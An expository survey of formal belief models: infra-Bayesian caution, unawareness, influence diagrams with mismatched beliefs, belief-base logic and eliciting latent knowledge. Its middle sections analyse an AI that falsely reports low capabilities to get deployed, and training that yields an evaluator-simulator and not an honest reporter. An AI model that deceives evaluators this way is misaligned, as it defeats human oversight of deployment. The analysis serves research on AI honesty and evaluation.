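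Aryal and colleagues tested their program on Newcomb's problem with $10 in the closed box, $1 in the other and an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The program made the better choice on each side of this threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it could have made the same choices with a single distribution for each policy. The test therefore supports comparing whole policies, which updateless decision theory also recommends. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why one shouldn't just combine that theory with ordinary Bayesian beliefs. The reply was mainly that Bayesian guarantees require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses.

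### How cautious, and about what

An agent that always plans for the worst may give up a lot of reward. Aryal and colleagues measured this by having agents choose between two actions, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first action also has a small chance of losing 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky.

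| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. In a safe world, the lower-reward action yields 0.4 less per round on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to choosing it 99 times.

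Appel and Kosoy reply to this kind of objection that an agent with low regret for every hypothesis must do about as well as the best guarantee among its true hypotheses. Suppose Ann may buy at most one ticket per round. If she also considers the hypothesis that the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.6, and it is true, she must learn to earn at least about 0.1 per round, which she can do by buying tickets on rain. She stays cautious only about questions that none of her true hypotheses settles. In the experiment, "this world is safe" was not a separate hypothesis with its own guarantee. The reply is weaker where a single mistake is fatal, because the agent may have to try an action to find out that it is safe. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, no mistake is permanent, because each hypothesis offers the same guarantee in every round.

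Choosing the sets is a harder problem. If the chance of rain is really 0.7, the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 is wrong, and the ticket against rain loses 0.1 on average, though it had seemed to risk no average loss. The ends of an interval are assumptions too. A wider interval is less likely to be wrong but gives a weaker guarantee. With an interval from 0 to 1, each ticket has a worst-case value of −0.4.

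Kosoy gives the agent many sets of hypotheses and a prior over those sets, so that only one set needs to be both true and informative. This is a much weaker requirement than having the exact truth among the hypotheses. A designer could get such sets by taking hypotheses that are too complex to use and replacing each with a simpler set that contains it. But sets informative enough to act on may still be too detailed to compute with, and the theorems don't rule this out.

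### What an agent cannot express

To leave the chance of rain open, Ann must have thought of rain. Economists say that an agent is unaware of a possibility if it has never occurred to the agent. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who did not foresee that a disease like AIDS could exist. They prove that ordinary models, in which events are sets of states, can't represent this. They require three things of an agent, here Bob, who is unaware of an event E:

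- **Plausibility.** He doesn't know E, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
- **KU introspection.** He never knows that he is unaware of E specifically. (He may know that there is something he is unaware of.)
- **AU introspection.** He is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Ordinary models also include necessitation, by which Bob knows whatever is true in every state. The contradiction takes four steps:

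1. Suppose Bob is unaware of E. By AU introspection, he is unaware of the event "Bob is unaware of E".
2. By plausibility, he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of E.
3. By KU introspection, "Bob does not know that he is unaware of E" is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, he knows this, which contradicts step 2.

So Bob can't be unaware of anything. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects step 4, arguing that real unawareness violates necessitation, and proposes a revised rule. Dekel and colleagues had already considered a weaker rule, that someone aware of an event knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it rains, it rains". Under this rule, if Bob is unaware of one event, he is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

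The weaker rule has such a strong effect because every trivial truth holds in every state. A model whose events are sets of states can't distinguish "if it rains, it rains" from "if AIDS exists, AIDS exists", so the doctor must know both or neither. Dekel and colleagues suggest changing what a state is, though they could have blamed the treatment of these two statements as the same event. In ordinary models, the states are both the modeller's descriptions of the world and the agent's. If Bob has never thought of rain, his descriptions shouldn't mention it.

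Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, build a model for several agents on this idea. It has many separate state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes how projections connect them, sending each state in a richer space to its counterpart in a poorer one. With a coin and the weather, there are four spaces:

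| Vocabulary | States |
|---|---|
| Coin and weather | heads and rain, heads and dry, tails and rain, tails and dry |
| Coin only | heads, tails |
| Weather only | rain, dry |
| Neither | one blank state |

The spaces form a lattice, so any two have a least rich space above them both and a richest space below them both. Suppose the coin shows heads and it is raining, but Bob has thought only of the coin and hasn't looked at it. The states he considers possible are "heads" and "tails" in the second space. In those states, "it is raining" and "Bob does not know that he is unaware of rain" are neither true nor false. The sentence about Bob is therefore no longer true in every state, and the proof fails at step 3.

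If Ann is aware of both the coin and the weather, she can know that Bob is unaware of rain and expect him to leave his umbrella at home. Bob can form beliefs about her beliefs about the coin, but he can't suspect that she is thinking about rain, because his whole belief hierarchy has to use his own vocabulary. A universal type structure for such agents therefore needs types for each vocabulary, and rules for how a type with a richer vocabulary appears to an agent with a poorer one. Sander Heinsalu proved in 2014 that such a structure exists. It is universal only relative to the modeller's vocabulary, since an event the modeller hasn't thought of appears in none of the spaces.

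*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) replaces the lattice with a single collection of partial descriptions, ordered by how much detail they contain. It proves that every system of awareness, knowledge and belief that meets certain axioms can be represented this way. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) applies the lattice to the design of economic mechanisms. In its model, an agent that hasn't thought of one of the items on offer has its true preferences over the other items, so overlooking an item never causes it to get anything wrong. This is a strong idealisation, since people who overlook a fact often assume something false in its place.

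Bets show the difference between being uncertain about a question and never having thought of it. Suppose Ann's probability interval for rain runs from 0 to 1. She would pay nothing for a ticket on rain alone and nothing for a ticket against it, but she would pay up to 1 for the pair, because one of them will pay 1. Bob, who has never thought of rain, has no reason to want either ticket. He can't work out what the pair is worth without first thinking of rain, so if Ann explained the tickets to him, he would no longer be unaware of it.

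Each framework lacks something that the other has. Appel and Kosoy fix the list of possible observations in advance, so no set of distributions covers an observation that isn't on the list. The lattice represents what is missing from Bob's list but provides no rule for how he should prepare for it. An infra-Bayesian agent could add an outcome called "something else", but it would have to decide how bad and how likely that outcome might be. If, whatever the agent did, "something else" could have any probability and be as bad as possible, every action would have the same worst-case value, and the agent would have no basis for choosing.

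## Finite models of AI agents' beliefs about one another

Many of the models described so far are too large to write down or rely on a device that nobody can build. A much simpler model is enough to predict a single interaction. Suppose a human evaluator is deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and the AI is wrong about what she is testing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) uses two small diagrams to represent what the evaluator and the AI believe about the test and about each other.

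### An evaluation that the AI misunderstands

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, agents' decisions and agents' payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides. Every other arrow shows that one thing affects another. The modeller supplies the probabilities.

In the example, the AI's capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI observes its capability level and reports "low" or "high". The human then decides whether to deploy it. The human is testing the AI's honesty, but the AI thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities.

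| | True diagram | The AI's diagram |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The capabilities and the report | The report only |
| Her payoff if she deploys | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if they are high |
| Her payoff if she doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| The AI's payoff | 1 if she deploys it, −1 if not | The same |

An ordinary influence diagram leaves no room for this mistake, because the modeller assumes that all the agents know the diagram is correct. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore combine each diagram with a probability distribution for each agent over all such combinations. Two combinations are enough here:

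- The honesty model contains the true diagram. In it, the human is certain of the honesty model and the AI is certain of the capability model.
- The capability model contains the AI's diagram. In it, both agents are certain of the capability model.

These two entries determine an infinite belief hierarchy for each agent. For instance, the human knows that the AI is mistaken, and the AI believes that they both know they are in a capability test, that they both know that they both know this, and so on.

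Foxabbott and colleagues call such a combination "self-referential", since the capability model assigns a probability to itself. But this circularity is harmless, as it is in Harsanyi's types. Neither model contains a sentence that is true exactly when it is not believed, and the framework requires every agent to be certain of its own beliefs. The pair is also far from universal, since the modeller would have to add another model to represent any doubt the AI had about the purpose of the test.

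### Beliefs without a common prior

Game theorists usually assume that differences in belief come only from differences in information. Under this assumption, the agents start with a common prior, a single probability distribution over the possible situations, and each updates it on what they learn. In this example, the AI gives the honesty model probability zero in both models, so a common prior would also have to give it probability zero. But then nothing the human learned could make her certain of the honesty model. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, according to which situations with a common prior have measure zero among all possible situations.

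They prove that their framework is equivalent to games in tree form without a common prior, at the stage where each agent knows its own type. Strategies in one framework correspond to strategies in the other that give each agent the same expected payoff, calculated from that agent's own beliefs. A Nash equilibrium therefore exists if there are finitely many models, every variable has finitely many values, and agents forget nothing they have seen or done.

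However, some of these equilibria make little sense. In one, the AI always reports "low", and the human would choose at random whether to deploy in the capability model. The human is certain of the honesty model, so her expected payoff doesn't depend on what she would do in the capability model. The AI loses nothing by always reporting "low" to a human who chooses at random, so both agents are playing best responses. But the AI believes that the human is certain of the capability model. In that model she learns nothing from the report, and her expected payoff from deploying is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the AI has no reason to expect a rational human to choose at random.

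### Solving the deepest beliefs first

Foxabbott and colleagues' alternative limits the depth of the agents' beliefs. In a model of depth 0, an agent treats all other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In a model of depth *k*, agents have beliefs only about models of depth *k* − 1 or less. The modeller works out the best response at the deepest level where an agent has beliefs, replaces those beliefs with the resulting behaviour, and repeats until only behaviour is left.

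For the example, they use depth 3 and suppose the AI believes that the human expects a truthful report.

| Who chooses | What she or it expects | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The human, as the AI imagines her | The AI reports truthfully | Deploy only after a report of "low" |
| The AI | The human deploys only after "low" | Always report "low" |
| The actual human | The AI always reports "low" | Deploy only if the report is true |

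The AI expects the human to deploy it every time, which would give it a payoff of 1. In fact she deploys it only when its capabilities are low, so its average payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It would have received 1 by telling the truth. Its choice is rational given its beliefs, but its false belief about the human lowers its payoff by 0.2.

Foxabbott and colleagues say that this method guarantees common knowledge of rationality. That seems too strong, because the AI at the bottom of the hierarchy doesn't choose what it does. The modeller does, and the prediction can depend on the modeller's choice. Suppose the imagined human instead expected the AI always to report "low". She would still deploy after "low", for the average of 0.4 calculated above, but she would have no basis for deciding what to do after "high", which she never expects to see. If she would also deploy after "high", the AI would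 have no reason to prefer either report.

### Beliefs as lists of formulas

Influence diagrams are suited to predicting what agents will do. To work out what their beliefs imply, a modeller can use the universal model from Lorini's *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019), in which each agent has a list of formulas that it explicitly believes.

The formulas are built from basic facts, "not", "and", and "this agent explicitly believes that". A state specifies which basic facts are true and lists the formulas each agent explicitly believes. An agent considers a state possible if everything on its list is true there, and it implicitly believes whatever is true in all the states it considers possible.

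Suppose Ann's list may contain "heads" and "Bob explicitly believes heads", and Bob's may contain "heads" and "not heads". Each of them has four possible lists and the coin has two sides, so there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states. If Ann's list contains only the formula about Bob, the states she considers possible are the 16 in which "heads" is on Bob's list. Bob implicitly believes heads in all of them, so Ann implicitly believes that Bob implicitly believes heads, although she has no opinion about the coin herself.

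These 32 states include every combination of lists, so they form the universal model relative to the two vocabularies. An agent's list can contain only formulas from its vocabulary, so the vocabulary works like the limits on awareness in models of unawareness. The model doesn't make the usual assumptions that agents are consistent and introspective. If Bob's list contains both of his formulas, he considers no state possible and implicitly believes everything. If Ann's list contains only "heads", she believes heads, but she considers it possible that her list is empty, so she doesn't believe that she believes heads. Lorini leaves introspective agents to later work.

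If the vocabulary includes every formula, the model has infinitely many states. An agent whose list contains only the formula α then considers possible exactly the states where α is true. Lorini says this agent "only believes" α, and Brandenburger and Keisler would say it assumes α. The model is therefore complete for the language of the lists, even though this language includes "not". Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the formulas on a list can describe what is on other lists but not which states an agent considers possible, so they can't express the diagonal formula D.

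The liar paradox doesn't arise in this language either. It would require a formula α equivalent to "Ann does not explicitly believe α". Adding α to Ann's list makes the quoted formula false but can't change whether α is true, because α's truth could depend on that addition only if α contained "Ann explicitly believes α", which is longer than α. So the two formulas are never equivalent when every formula is in the vocabulary. This protection comes from the grammar, which has no names or code numbers for formulas, and it would not extend to an agent that also reasons in arithmetic.

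The modeller has a richer language than the agents, with operators for implicit belief and for only believing. Lorini proves that with implicit belief alone, the same formulas are valid in the universal model as in ordinary models of belief, some of which leave out belief hierarchies. Once the language includes "only believes", more formulas are valid in the universal model than in ordinary models. The formulas valid in the universal model are then the same as those valid in a universal model built level by level.

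### What a computer can check

*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (De Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2023) presents a program for checking these models. The user supplies a finite vocabulary, the actual facts and lists, and a formula, and the program determines whether the formula is true.

One of their examples is a hiring committee with three members and three candidates. Each member votes in secret for one candidate and may not vote for a co-author. Every candidate with at least one vote gets an interview. Member 1 has written a paper with candidate 1, member 2 with candidate 2 and member 3 with candidate 3. Everyone knows these rules and learns that only candidates 2 and 3 will get interviews.

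Member 2 can't have voted for candidate 2, and candidate 1 received no votes, so member 2 voted for candidate 3. For the same reason, member 3 voted for candidate 2. Member 1 knows that she voted for candidate 2, so she can work out all three votes. Members 2 and 3 can't tell whether she voted for candidate 2 or candidate 3. The program confirms that each member believes exactly this about the votes.

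De Lima and colleagues then add to member 1's list that member 2 explicitly believes the rules and the results. Member 1 now believes that member 2 can draw these conclusions. But she doesn't believe that these are his only beliefs, because her list doesn't rule out that he has more information.

Even with only three committee members, the model in the first example has 2³⁰⁹ states, a number with 94 digits. A program that went through the states one by one solved none of the test cases within ten minutes. De Lima and colleagues' program instead translates the question into a logical formula about the contents of the lists.

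| Committee members | Time for beliefs about votes | Time with beliefs about another member's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 8 | 0.10 seconds | 91 seconds |
| 10 | 0.25 seconds | No answer |

The times for larger committees may make the method look faster than it is. The tested formulas are true only for committees of three members, and a single counterexample is enough to show that a claim about all possible states is false.

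In general, the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, because it needs to store just one state for each level of "Ann believes that Bob believes". But the problem is as hard as any that can be solved in this much memory, and no known algorithm always solves it in polynomial time. If all the states are already written out, checking a formula of individual belief takes only polynomial time, but the list of states may be too long to store.

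Letting an agent privately add a formula to its list doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class. If members 2 and 3 each learn how member 1 voted, all three members know every vote. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (2024) also derives an agent's desires from its list, using the facts that the agent explicitly believes bring a reward.

### Whether a trained AI has such a model

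If a designer builds a program around a belief base, its explicit beliefs are the ones listed there. A trained AI system has no such list, so a modeller needs another reason to attribute a particular model of the world to it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents an AI's beliefs as a causal model, an influence diagram with probabilities. It justifies this with a theorem that two of its co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, published in 2024.

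The theorem concerns agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. Suppose an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and the station's wind gauge jams at "no wind". To keep giving good answers about the wind, the AI must estimate it from how common wind is and from the temperature and rainfall. An agent that responded optimally to every change of this kind would need the right probabilities for how all these variables affect one another. Richens and Everitt prove that as an agent approaches this standard, the model implicit in its choices approaches the true causal model.

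This is a good reason to ascribe a causal model to a very capable agent, although no actual system responds optimally to every possible change. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its payoff through anything else in the environment. The evaluation example violates this condition, because the AI's report affects its payoff through the human's decision. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to such cases. Even where the theorem applies, it supports ascribing beliefs about the environment, not a whole hierarchy of beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

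Philosophers also disagree about whether beliefs are internal representations or dispositions to behave in certain ways. Friedl and colleagues don't take a side, but the theorem fits the dispositional view more easily, since it derives the model from what the agent would do under different conditions.

### Finding out what the AI believes

Developers would still need to find out what the AI's model contains. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", the task of training an AI to report what it knows, even about things its developers can't observe. In a longer version of *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott and colleagues say their framework might apply to this problem, since the developers and the AI may have different models of the world.

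Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which give the value that the agent itself considers most probable. A football referee who repeats a linesman's rare mistake is honest but not truthful. They make three simplifying assumptions:

1. The agent's model has the same variables as the true model.
2. The agent is right about whatever it directly observes.
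3. Each question asks for the value of one variable, in a language that the agent and the developers share.

Under these assumptions and the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, a sufficiently capable agent's answer is honest exactly when it is true, provided that the agent's observations determine the correct answer. Rewarding true answers might therefore train honesty, but developers can reward only answers that seem true to them.

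Suppose an engineer trains an AI to say whether code is correct, and every label she gives during training is right. The AI might learn to say whether code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both behaviors get full reward in training, but they differ later, when the AI sees code with a bug too subtle for her to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favor some agents that perform optimally in training over others, then training may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator.

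The "impossibility" in the title is the lack of a guarantee that training will produce an honest agent. The main theorem doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest one, or how likely this is. It relies mostly on the premise of indifference, since a method that might produce any optimal agent might obviously produce an unwanted one. The theorem doesn't rule out success with a method that favours honest agents for some other reason, for example by examining what happens inside the AI. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such methods but don't offer a solution.

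The theorem also doesn't limit which beliefs a model can represent. Friedl and colleagues assume that a causal model captures everything the agent believes about its environment. The honest agent and the one that simulates the engineer may even have the same causal model and differ only in what they are trying to do with their answers. Someone who knew the AI's model completely would know that the AI considers the code faulty, whatever it told the engineer.

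*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that must state in words the hidden variables behind its predictions and is trained with a penalty for explanations that don't support its conclusions. This would make dishonest explanations harder to sustain, but only for beliefs that the system can put into words. According to the paper, the system's internal representations could also contain beliefs that it can't put into words. Friedl and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming shared variables, and they ask what it would mean to honestly answer a question about a variable that has no counterpart in one's own model.
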